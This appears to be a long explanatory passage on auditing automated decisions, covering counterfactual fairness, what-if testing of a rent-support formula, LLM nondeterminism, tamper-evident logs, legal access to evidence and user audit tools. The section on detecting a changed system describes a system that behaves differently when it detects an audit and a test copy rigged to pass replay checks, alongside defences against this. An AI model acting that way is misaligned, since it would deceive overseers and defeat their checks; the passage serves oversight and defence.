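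A what-if result is more useful when the system receives the characteristic being changed. If the scores stay the same across many varied cases, the system probably does not use that characteristic directly. The overseer still has to test proxies and compare approval rates.

Finding the 10-point gap does not settle whether the city may reward long stays. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, draw a diagram of university admissions in which race affects the outcome through an applicant's choice of department, qualifications, hobbies and address. They distinguish fair routes from unfair ones. To use a similar diagram, the city would have to state which routes it accepts, though people could still disagree with its choices.

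An unchanged result also does not show whether the recorded facts are right. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio would have brought approval, she can work out that hers is already low enough, but if it tells her about some other input, she learns nothing about the error. The bank could find the error more quickly by showing her the recorded data and asking if it is correct.

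### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness that can catch the problem with years at an address. A decision is *counterfactually fair* to a person if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different group, once everything that group membership causes has changed too:

> P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the system's output and y is any value it can take. A is the protected characteristic, a is its actual value, and a′ is an alternative value. X is the other recorded inputs, and U is the background factors that group membership does not cause. The arrow means setting A to a value and letting its effects follow.

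Take a recent migrant with 4 years at the address, no contract and no missed payments, who scores 58. Assume that migration explains the whole 5-year gap between the groups. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to this person. Four years is 1 year above the migrants' average.
2. Change the person's group.
3. Recalculate whatever the group affects. One year above the other group's average is 9 years, so the score becomes 68.

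The city refuses the real applicant but would approve the counterfactual one, so the formula is not counterfactually fair to this person. A plain what-if test on nationality found no difference.

The two methods can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the city tries to correct the gap by adding 5 years to every recent migrant's record. The same applicant now counts as having 9 years, scores 68 points, and gets support. If a tester changes only the nationality, the extra years disappear, the score falls to 58, and the applicant no longer gets support. But a non-migrant version of this applicant would have lived in the city for 9 years and also scored 68, so the corrected formula is counterfactually fair. A court might still object to a formula that counts years differently by nationality.

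Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also tend to buy red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that leaves race out and sets prices by car colour alone unfairly overcharges people of that race. Under the example's simple linear assumptions, a model that includes race can separate aggressive drivers from people who merely own red cars.

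The researchers also tested the idea on records of 21,790 American law students. A model that predicted first-year grades without using race or sex still changed its predictions when the researchers changed students' race in a simulation. The counterfactually fair models were slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.918 or 0.929, compared with 0.894 for the first model. These results depend on the causal assumptions the researchers used to simulate the students.

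Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions generally can't be disproved, even with experiments on every variable. In the rent example, the finding of unfairness depends largely on the assumption that migration explains the whole gap. If recent migrants move more often mainly because they are younger, and migration itself accounts for less than a year of the gap, the counterfactual applicant also scores below 60 and the decision no longer counts as unfair.

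Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactual fairness is much the same as requiring equal rates of favourable decisions for each group. If so, an overseer could compare approval rates without the causal model. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. Kusner and colleagues had also warned that averages can hide opposite effects on individuals. An office should probably compare approval rates first because that takes far less work, but equal rates would not justify a finding about one applicant.

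### "This change would have got the applicant approved"

Advice to applicants needs even more unstated premises:

1. The system approves the edited case.
2. The applicant could have made the change.
3. Making it would have left the applicant's other inputs as they are in the edited case.
4. The city would have applied the same rule.
5. So the change would have got the applicant approved.

The test shows only that the system approves the edited case. For the refused rent applicant, editing the record to show a permanent contract gives a score of 59, which is still a refusal. But suppose the applicant really did miss the payment, because a temporary job had ended. With a permanent contract, the wages would have continued and the rent would have been paid, so the applicant would have scored 64 and been approved.

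The mistake can also raise false hopes. An applicant with 4 years at the address, no contract and 1 missed payment scores 53, and adding a contract raises the score to 63. But if the only permanent job on offer requires moving, the years at the address drop to 0 and the score is 55. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe the same problem in lending. A borrower who changes jobs to raise their income also resets their length of employment, and may not know that the lender counts it.

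Waiting also changes several inputs. One flip for the refused applicant was to stay 6 more years at the address. But the formula counts only payments missed in the past year. If the applicant pays on time from now on, the score after 3 more years is 50 + 10 + 0 − 0 = 60, which is enough for approval, so advice based on that flip would double the wait.

In some models, a change also helps only up to a point. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender's model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so a borrower who is advised to stay in a job longer loses the benefit by staying too long. They also note that a loan decision includes an interest rate, so a borrower who learns how to qualify for a high-interest loan may still not know how to qualify for a low-interest one.

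These problems arise because the word "counterfactual" has two uses, which *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) compares. In explanations of AI, it refers to how a prediction changes when the inputs change, while in causal inference it refers to what an action would do in the world. A model can predict well from correlations that would no longer hold once someone acted.

### Causal models and Outcome-Explorer

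One response is to give the tool a *causal graph* of how the inputs affect one another and the score, with arrows running from causes to their direct effects. For the rent office, one arrow might run from the contract to missed payments, and others might run to the score from the contract, missed payments and years at the address. When a user adds a contract, the tool recalculates the missed payments and then the score. It ignores any arrows leading into the contract, because the user has set that value directly.

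*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) presents an interactive tool that displays such a graph to people without technical training. In a study with 18 lay users, people made 47 percent fewer changes to inputs that had no effect on the outcome when they used the tool than when they used SHAP, a common method for explaining predictions. This suggests that the graph helped them understand the model, but it does not show that a graph drawn for a rent office would describe tenants' lives correctly.

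Outcome-Explorer also makes its predictions from the causal model, so a city that had bought a scoring system could not simply attach the tool to it. The city would need a causal graph to compute the new inputs and pass them to the existing system.

The main cost is that the graph has to be right. The rent office's log might show that people with permanent contracts miss fewer payments, but more than one explanation fits that pattern:

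| Why this applicant missed a payment | Score with a permanent contract | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary work ended and the wages stopped | 64 | Approved |
| An illness caused the missed payment and also kept the applicant out of permanent work | 59 | Refused |

Hoque and Mueller say experts can draw the graph, software can search for it in the data, or people and software can work together. Software alone may fail to find the true graph because several graphs can fit the same data, so they want people to check the result.

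Research on *recourse*, the ability to obtain a better decision in future, also uses causal models. Huang and Grote describe how Karimi and colleagues look for the feasible action that would take a person the least effort, accounting for its knock-on effects, instead of the nearest edited case. This is closer to what an applicant needs, but it also depends on a correct causal graph.

An easier remedy is to state which inputs the test held fixed. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) defines counterfactual explanations relative to inputs held at stated values, and finds that the competing notions of dependence agree when a condition called independence holds. The city could write, "With a permanent contract and the same missed payment, the score would be 59." For a single disputed case, the caseworker can also ask the applicant why they missed the payment.

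### Combinations that no applicant has

Changing one detail in a record and holding everything else fixed can produce an impossible case. Suppose a tester changes a job applicant's sex from female to male but leaves a period of maternity leave in the record. The test still shows what the model outputs for that record, but the output may be due more to the odd combination than to the applicant's sex.

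Deleting the maternity leave makes the record plausible, but the test then changes two things, and either could flip the outcome. The tester can run three versions: one with only the sex changed, one with only the leave deleted and one with both changes. If deleting the leave alone flips the outcome, the employer may be penalising maternity leave, which would be a serious finding in itself.

Unusual combinations of applicant details matter little in the rent formula, because it adds points the same way for everyone. A trained model is less predictable when an edited case looks nothing like its training cases. Before relying on a changed decision, an overseer can search the decision log for real applicants similar to the edited case. If there are none, the result is weak evidence of how the system treats actual people.

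### Choosing among several flips

The search for the refused rent applicant found four routes to approval, and no input appears in all of them. The city could truthfully write to the applicant that a contract and one more year would have been enough, or that six more years would have been. A reader would blame insecure work after reading the first letter and a recent move after reading the second.

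*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds a related, general difficulty. Explanations that give necessary reasons are short, but a decision may not have one. Explanations that give sufficient reasons always exist, but there can be very many of them. Even unlimited computing may therefore not produce a single true reason for a refusal.

Someone therefore has to choose which explanation to give, and Barocas and colleagues warn that this choice gives the deployer power. A lender could pick the explanation that steers a borrower towards the most profitable interest rate. Even a deployer that honestly looks for the easiest change can mislead people, because the search favours things they can alter. Someone might be told to earn more without learning that a different recorded race would also have changed the outcome.

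Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a rejected job applicant who would have been hired with one more year of experience, the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. He would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that he may contest the decision because it depended on race, as long as that dependence is robust enough to justify a review. This seems right, because the size of a change has no bearing on whether the employer was allowed to consider the factor that changed. An overseer looking for discrimination should test the forbidden inputs directly and not wait for a search for the smallest change to suggest them.

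Finding that a permitted input flips a decision can also help someone contest it. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but wouldn't if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the link between diet and fatigue may hold for most people. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a condition in which patients tend to have too much iron, so he can argue that the link doesn't apply to him, though he needs to know a fair amount of medicine to do so.

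Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own what-if tests, with help from a caseworker who knows the field and the system. This would at least stop the deployer from choosing every explanation. The number of tests would have to be limited, since enough answers could reveal the model or other people's data. Huang and Grote present this as a pragmatic proposal and have not tried it.

### When the model changes

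Suppose the city tells the refused applicant in March that a contract and a clean payment record would have been enough. By September the applicant has both and applies again with 64 points, but the city has raised its threshold to 65. The explanation was true of the March decision, but the applicant had treated it as advice about the next one.

Lenders regularly retrain credit models, which can change the result in the same way. Barocas and colleagues mention recessions as one reason for retraining. Another is that many borrowers may change their behaviour because of the explanations they received, so good advice can become outdated partly because people follow it.

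Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. A lender would then have to grant the loan to an applicant who made the recommended changes, even if its model had changed in the meantime. Barocas and colleagues agree that explanations may not serve their purpose without some such guarantee, but they do not say whether this is the right solution.

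The promise suits a rent office better than a bank. A city could honour its March advice for a year at modest cost. If a bank changed its model because similar borrowers had started to default, keeping the promise could leave someone with a loan they can't repay. A time limit would reduce that risk. In either case, the letter should give the date, the system version and how long the promise lasts, and the deployer should store a copy in the decision record so that the next caseworker can find it.

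### What an overseer may write in a finding

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that justifies reviewing a decision from evidence that justifies overturning it. Most what-if results justify only a review. The clearest exception is a result in which correcting a false input changes the decision, because the overseer can check the correct value against its source.

| Result | What the overseer may write | What a stronger finding would need |
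|---|---|---|
| Changing only the recorded protected characteristic flips the outcome | "With this applicant's other inputs, the system's outcome depended on the recorded ethnicity." | The rest of the file, to see whether a person had other grounds; tests on other cases, to see how many people it affects |
| The same change moves the score but not the outcome | "The system deducted 4 points for the recorded ethnicity. This did not change the outcome." | Tests on applicants closer to the threshold |
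| The same change has no effect | "In the cases tested, the system did not respond to this field." | Tests of proxies and a comparison of outcomes between groups |
| Changing a suspected proxy flips the outcome | "With 8 years at the address instead of 3, the system approves this applicant." | Evidence that the input differs between groups, and an assessment of the city's reasons for using it |
| Correcting a false input flips the outcome | "On the correct facts, the system approves this applicant." | Usually nothing more, unless there were other grounds for refusal |
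| Changing an accurate, permitted input flips the outcome | "The system approves the edited case, with all other inputs held fixed." | Evidence that the applicant could make the change, and of what else it would alter |
| Several different changes flip the outcome | "Each of these changes leads to approval," with the full list and the method of choosing them | Evidence from outside the test before calling any one of them the main reason |
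| The flip depends on a combination that no recorded applicant has | "The system responds this way to a combination absent from the log." | A similar result on realistic cases |
| The deployer has since changed the model or threshold | "Version 3, with a threshold of 60, would have approved the edited case." | A new test on the current system, or a promise from the deployer to honour the old result |

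## Access to the deployed system and checks that the test is faithful

In March, a tenant applied for rent support with 7 years and 8 months at the address, no permanent contract and 1 missed payment. The city's software rounded the years down to 7, so the score was 59 and the city refused the application. In June, a caseworker suspected that the tenant's district had lowered the score, changed the district in the file and ran the system again. The new score was 61, enough for approval.

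The formula doesn't use the district, even though the district seems to have decided the case. The city updated its software in May, and the new version rounds to the nearest year. The unchanged file would also have scored 61 in June.

A what-if result is evidence about a past decision only if the tested system is the one that made it. The overseer needs a copy of that system, a way to check that the copy matches the original, and permission to run tests on it.

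### What the deployer has to keep

| Part of the system | What can go wrong if the test uses a later one |
|---|---|
| Model version | A retrained model gives the same inputs a different score |
| Preprocessing, which turns source data into inputs | 7 years and 8 months becomes 8 years instead of 7 |
| Threshold | The same score leads to a different outcome |
| External data | The payment register now shows a corrected entry |
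| Prompt, for a language model | The city has reworded its standing instructions |
| Settings, for a language model | The model chooses its words more or less randomly than before |
| Retrieved text, for a language model | The model reads this year's rulebook instead of last year's |

A good decision record identifies most of these, but a test also needs a working copy, so the record is little help if the city has deleted the version it names. The surrounding software can matter too. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial tasks, logged the versions of the programming language, operating system and software libraries for each trial, along with the model's settings and a code identifying the exact model.

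A deployer has less control over a language model that it rents from a supplier. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) warns that a new release can change the action a model takes on the same case, and that a supplier's service can remove the settings needed to recreate an earlier run. The city could require its supplier to keep each version available until the deadline for appeals has passed. In *Beyond Explanation*, the independent researcher Stewart (2026) proposes requiring organisations to test the version that made the decision. He compares this to the legal rule that a court may draw conclusions against a party that loses evidence it should have kept.

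When an agent looks up external data during a case, the tester also has to choose between using the live source and a stored response. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that these two tests answer different questions. If the rent office's agent checks the payment register again in June, the test shows how the city would treat the tenant now. To find out what drove the March decision, the tester has to give the agent the register's March response.

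### Replaying recorded cases

The simplest check on a copy is replay, running recorded cases through it unchanged and comparing the results with the record. Suppose the copy would give a different result for a share p of all recorded cases. The chance that n randomly chosen cases show no mismatch is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

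If 300 cases all match, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that the mismatch rate is below about 1 percent. A single mismatch among 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 percent, but finding out why that case differs is more useful than recalculating the bound.

The overseer should draw the cases, because a deployer could pick ones it knows will match. The comparison should cover scores as well as outcomes. Suppose the copy scores everyone 1 point too low. Only applicants whose correct score is exactly 60, the cutoff, would get a different outcome. If they make up one applicant in 200, a random sample of 300 cases would show no difference in outcomes about 22 percent of the time, even though every score would be wrong.

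Replay should also start from the earliest data the deployer has stored. In the opening example, the recorded input was 7 years. If the caseworker entered 7, the new software would return 59 and match the record. The caseworker would find the rounding error only by starting from the date the tenant moved in.

A match across the whole log is weak evidence of a match in any short period. A random sample of 300 cases from a full year includes only about six from any given week, so it could easily miss a faulty version that ran for a few days. To check one disputed decision, the overseer should replay that case and others decided at about the same time.

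### When the same file gets different answers

The rent formula gives the refused applicant 49 points on every run, but a language model might invite a job applicant on one run and reject the same CV on the next.

Part of this variation is deliberate. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable piece. Fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random choices, makes those choices repeatable. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculated probabilities can also change between runs, which fixing the seed does not prevent.

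A model's answers to the same request can change because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and how the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), when two possible next pieces of text are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. Everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

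Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by Willison (2025), finds that changing load on the server is the main reason for this variation. A CV could therefore get a different answer at a busy hour than at a quiet one. A summary of this study, posted on OpenAI's community forum, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts on standard software, but only one after the researchers made the order of addition independent of batch size. The fix slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running language models. A city could switch on such a mode if it runs its own model, but if it rents one, it depends on what the supplier offers.

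Eighty different texts may contain fewer than 80 different decisions, since many may differ only in wording. The outcome and any facts stated in the text matter more to an overseer than the wording. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* measured how often models repeated their actions on 32 financial cases. With the temperature at zero and the version fixed, a single agent and a group of ten agents both reproduced the usual action for every case in all five repetitions. With the temperature unset and the seed varied, reproducibility fell to 91 percent for the single agent and 79 percent for the group.

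An agent can also reach the same decision through different steps. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes between repeating the decision, using the same tools, and using them in the same order. If the rent office's agent refuses a tenant twice but checks the payment register only once, comparing the outcomes won't reveal the difference. Someone reviewing the individual case would still want to know that one refusal was made without evidence.

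If the live system runs at a higher temperature, testing it only at temperature zero is easier but doesn't reproduce how it behaves in use. An applicant whom the live system invites 70 percent of the time might be invited on every test run, which would hide how much the decision depended on chance.

Instead, the tester can repeat both versions of the file and compare how often each succeeds. Suppose a hiring model advances the unchanged file in 14 of 20 runs and the edited file in 10 of 20. The rates are 70 and 50 percent, and the margin of error for the difference is:

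> 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 20 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.30, or 30 points

The 20-point difference is smaller than its margin of error, so it doesn't yet show that the edit has an effect. The edit may lower the applicant's chances by as much as 50 points or raise them by as much as 10. If the true rates are 70 and 50 percent, the tester needs about 90 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

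Running each version once would be much worse. If the model advances the unchanged file 70 percent of the time, two runs of that file disagree 42 percent of the time, and a tester could easily mistake that for a flip. That much variation is also a problem in itself, because the employer would have to explain why a qualified person's interview depended on which run was used.

Even a perfect copy of one of these systems will not always match the record on replay. The tester can therefore run each sampled case through the copy twice and use the rate at which the two runs disagree as a baseline. Suppose they disagree in 8 percent of cases. If the first run also differs from the record in about 8 percent, there is no sign that the copy differs from the system that made the decisions. A mismatch rate of 20 percent would suggest that the version, the prompt or some other part has changed.

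### Detecting a changed system or log

A system can behave differently when it detects an audit. Stewart also warns that a company could adjust the test system's answers to common edits while the live system continues to discriminate. Replay can't rule this out, because a copy built to deceive could look up the answers to recorded cases, pass all 300 checks and then give harmless answers to the edited files.

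Version fingerprints help show which software the overseer is testing. A standard program converts a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single character in the file produces a different code. The city can store the codes for its model, preprocessing and threshold files in every decision record, and an overseer can calculate them again for the test copy. If the codes match, the files are the same. A city that rents its model can't do this, because the supplier holds the files. Instead, it can run the same made-up cases every week and look for changes in the results that are larger than the usual variation.

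The fingerprints are only as trustworthy as the log that holds them. In a *tamper-evident log*, the software calculates a code for each record from its contents and the code of the record before it. If someone alters record 500, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. The deployer could recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest code to someone outside its control, such as the regulator. If anyone then changes an earlier record, the recalculated chain won't match the code the regulator holds.

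The overseer can't tell from such a log that an entry was false from the start, or that the city never logged an application. They can look for missing applications by comparing the log with the letters the city has sent.

The strongest check is to compare the test system with live decisions on cases the deployer can't recognise as tests. A regulator could send made-up applications through the ordinary online form, in pairs that differ only in one detail, and later run the same pairs on the test system. If the live system treats the two applications in a pair differently and the test system doesn't, the regulator has found a serious problem. Stewart proposes unannounced tests of this kind with unusual edits, compulsory logging of any difference between test and live processing, and penalties like those for cheating in car emissions tests. Made-up applications take up staff time and could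 lead to a real payment, so the regulator would need legal authority and a way to cancel them. Fingerprints and replay are probably enough for most offices unless somebody has reason to suspect deception.

### Court cases with and without evidence

All these checks require the overseer to have access to the system. Stewart collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions to see how access relates to success in legal disputes. They covered employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms. Success meant a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or injunction for the people affected, or a formal finding by a regulator.

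| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, 93 percent of those with access succeeded, compared with 9 percent of those without, or one in 11. Another table in the paper counts 13 resolved cases without access, but still only one success. In that case, public outcry and pressure from legislators led California to reverse mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits system.

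The difference is much too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show what access would do for someone who lacks it. Stewart says selection almost certainly explains some of it. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may grant access to claims that already look strong, and claimants may drop a case when the evidence shows nothing wrong. Government agencies had access in every resolved case they brought, and they also have more money and legal expertise than a refused applicant.

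The coding may widen the gap further. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system and no access if their claim was general. People who can make a specific claim probably have a better case to begin with. Stewart also did all the coding alone. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he gave 47 the same access rating, which shows that he was consistent but not that another researcher would agree.

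Access to evidence in these cases also didn't have to include running the system. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission used aggregate review to win a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, showing from patterns in the company's decisions that its hiring software rejected applicants over 55. The study is therefore weak evidence for what-if testing in particular, though it suggests that an explanation is a poor substitute for evidence. Four claimants received detailed explanations but no access to evidence, and all four lost.

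### A right to run tests

Stewart nevertheless proposes letting people test decisions against them without suing first. Within 30 days of a refusal, a person could ask for access to a separate test system, submit edited versions of their file and see the resulting scores. They would get at most 50 tests. A standard set covering the main protected characteristics would take 10 to 15, and the person could use the rest to check their own suspicions.

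In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 and rejects her because the threshold is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. She could then appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. A regulator would list the kinds of edits that should not affect a fair assessment, such as a different way of writing a name. Large shifts in an applicant's ranking would also be grounds for appeal, even if the outcome stayed the same.

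Like Huang and Grote's proposal, this would let the applicant choose what to change. But the limit of 50 tests suits systems that always give the same answer. With a model that varies between runs, running each of two files 20 times uses 40 tests and may still show nothing, as in the example above. A limit on the number of different edits, with as many repeats as each one needs, would work better.

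Someone also has to think of the right edit and interpret the result. Stewart acknowledges that trained testers, not individual home-seekers, usually carry out similar tests for housing discrimination in the United States. He suggests automatic standard tests, plain-language reports and publicly funded testing services. A tenant's adviser could do this work for the rent office's decisions, and would soon learn which edits are worth trying.

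Stewart expects few people to use the right, partly because Americans dispute about 8 million credit report entries a year, equal to 4 percent of the number of credit-active consumers. That comparison probably understates demand, because everyone eligible for a test would have just been refused, unlike most credit-active consumers. Even so, if the 460 applicants the rent office refused last year each used all 50 tests, the formula would run only 23,000 times. The main cost would be staff time for the appeals.

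### What EU law gives the applicant

European law doesn't go this far. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 at the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The credit assessment company gave her a score that suggested very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her not creditworthy. A what-if test on the score she was given would therefore have examined a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

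The judgment of February 2025 requires a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. It also held that the company must explain any difference between the score it gave her and the result of the actual assessment.

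A counterfactual explanation is therefore one acceptable way to inform someone, but the judgment does not require it. The judgment also does not address letting people run tests themselves, so the company could still choose which changes to describe. A separate part of the same GDPR article gives people the right to check that their personal data are correct, which helps someone like the tenant with the wrongly recorded missed payment.

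Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance*, covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not mention testing. For the rent office, the explanation would mean telling the tenant that the score was 59, what the threshold was, and whether the caseworker considered anything else.

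It is uncertain when the right to an explanation under Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026, and Osborne Clarke's markup of the amended text doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. The law firm Steptoe likewise notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) that the amendment leaves unchanged the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A refused applicant could argue that the right already exists, and a deployer could reply that no system yet counts as high-risk. Until a court or the European Commission settles this, a careful deployer would give the explanation, which takes little work if its records are in order.

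### Trade secrets and gaming

Deployers and their suppliers often object that outside access would expose trade secrets. Stewart answers that testing reveals how a system behaves without disclosing how it works inside, and that the limit of 50 tests prevents anyone from mapping it. This is plausible for a model with hundreds of inputs. It fails for the rent formula. Someone who knew that the formula adds and subtracts fixed points, and that years stop counting at some limit, could work out every number in it from five tests:

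| Years at address | Permanent contract | Missed payments | Score | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | 50 | The starting score |
| 1 | No | 0 | 52 | 2 points for each year |
| 0 | Yes | 0 | 60 | 10 points for a contract |
| 0 | No | 1 | 45 | 5 points off for a missed payment |
| 30 | No | 0 | 70 | Years stop counting at 10 |

The city has little reason to keep such a formula secret, since it is in effect a rule about who receives public money. A bank that has spent years developing a credit model has a better argument for secrecy. But the Court of Justice requires a company that relies on a trade secret to give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides whether secrecy comes first. National law cannot exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret.

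Gaming, where people change or misreport facts to get a better result, matters most when the deployer can't verify the inputs. An applicant who learns that a permanent contract earns 10 points might find a permanent job, which harms nobody, or forge a contract, which the city can check with the employer. Fraud-detection systems are more vulnerable because offenders could use the tests to learn which patterns to avoid. Stewart would allow people to test these systems only through licensed representatives. That seems a reasonable compromise, though a wrongly accused person would need to find a representative to run a test.

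### Privacy and data for outside auditors

Unlike a person testing their own file, an outside auditor who wants to compare groups needs other people's data, and the deployer may offer a reduced or disguised version to protect privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how this affects an audit by simulating auditors who measured gaps between groups in two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditors received summary statistics, individual records with the models' outputs, or individual records without them.

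This is one of the simplest audit tasks, but removing or anonymising parts of the individual records could still greatly increase the error rates. Both models and the restrictions on them were simulated, so the size of the effect in a real office is uncertain, though the mechanism is well known. A deployer that hands over only a tenth of its records leaves the auditor with too few cases to confirm a gap, as at the smaller rent office.

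Zaccour and colleagues note that generating *synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate the real ones, may remove unusual cases, which are more likely to involve people from minorities. If the few tenants who fled violence disappear from the synthetic log, the auditor can't find out how the city treated them. The researchers also warn that organisations could use poor data to appear cooperative while hiding disparities in their decisions.

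Totals can be a better option than damaged individual records. *Differential privacy* adds a small random amount to each total so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. This noise hardly affects totals for large groups. Zaccour and colleagues cite research in which such protection did not seriously weaken audits, provided the auditors used larger samples with equal numbers from each group. Small groups remain a problem because the same noise can heavily distort a total of eight people.

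The auditor also has to trust whoever calculated the totals. To avoid this, the auditor could write the program and have the city's analyst run it on the full log and return only the results. The program could also recalculate the log's chain of codes and compare the last one with the regulator's copy. If they match, the auditor would know, without seeing any tenant's file, that the city had not altered or dropped any records since depositing the code.

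## How well people use these tools

An overseer can have a complete log, a faithful copy of the system and permission to test it, and still miss a fault or report one that isn't there. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to give people a tool and compare their conclusions with known answers, which they rarely do. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) cite a count in which only 7 percent of papers proposing a method for generating counterfactual explanations tested it on users at all.

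Most user studies measure either satisfaction (how helpful people found a tool or explanation) or understanding (how well they can predict what the system will do). Finding problems is a different skill, and most of the evidence on it comes from studies of audit tools.

### Finding faults with audit tools

Some of the best evidence that people without technical training can find real faults comes from IndieLabel, a web tool for auditing software that rates how toxic online comments are. Lam, Gordon and colleagues tested it with 17 non-technical people in *End-User Audits* (2022). Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the procedure. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model to predict how that user would rate the rest of a much larger collection. The user then picks a topic, and the tool shows where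 the software's ratings differ from the predicted ones. Auditing several topics takes about half an hour.

Experts had already audited the same software, so Lam and colleagues could compare the participants' findings with known faults. Participants found problems that the experts had reported. They also found some that had received little attention, such as the software missing veiled forms of hate and flagging slurs that the targeted communities had reclaimed.

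A tenant's adviser could use the same approach on rent decisions by judging 20 files and having the tool list the refusals the adviser would probably have approved. But the software isn't always wrong when a user disagrees with it. Some IndieLabel users found a slur for people with intellectual disabilities acceptable unless it was used as an insult, while others never found it acceptable. The tool can also mispredict a user's ratings, so users should read the listed cases before reporting them.

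In the main study in *WeAudit*, 45 students at an American university spent 40 minutes looking for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. The screen opened with a single prompt, but users could switch to a page that showed the results of two prompts side by side. They spent 82.6 percent of their auditing time on the comparison page, and 74 percent of their 164 reports compared different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until noticing that the images for "Indian people" were of much better quality.

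People clearly like to compare, but the study can't show that the comparison page helped them find more harms, because no group worked without it and there was no list of known harms to check against. The researchers asked 84 online workers to check the reports, and on average about 80 percent could understand why the report's author saw harm. This shows that the reports were clear, but not that they were right. Images are also easier to compare than decisions. Two rent files may differ in every field, so a tool for comparing them would have to pick pairs that differ in only one or two.

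*Beyond Bias Detection* tested how well people identify the groups that government AI systems might harm. Its 110 online participants each read descriptions of up to three systems, out of 13, and chose groups from a list. The researchers had already listed the groups they expected each system might harm. Although 81.5 percent of participants named at least one expected group, participants found only 51.6 percent of the expected groups on average. They identified race and national origin at least 86 percent of the time when those were relevant, but gender only 50 percent, age 43 percent and parental status 29 percent. They also named groups, such as veterans, that the researchers didn't expect any of the systems to harm.

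The researchers judged answers against their own opinion, and participants saw only a written description. Even so, an office that relies on whatever harms come to mind will probably overlook parents and older people. The paper suggests a checklist of affected groups, which would be easy to add, but the study didn't test it.

*I think this is fair* analysed answers from 26 people with no AI training who used a credit dashboard. They looked at a model's decisions on 200 people, chose which features it should treat fairly, and picked a fairness measure for each. They chose six features on average, often including whether the applicant had a telephone. Nine said the measures took a lot of time and effort to understand, and sessions lasted nearly two hours.

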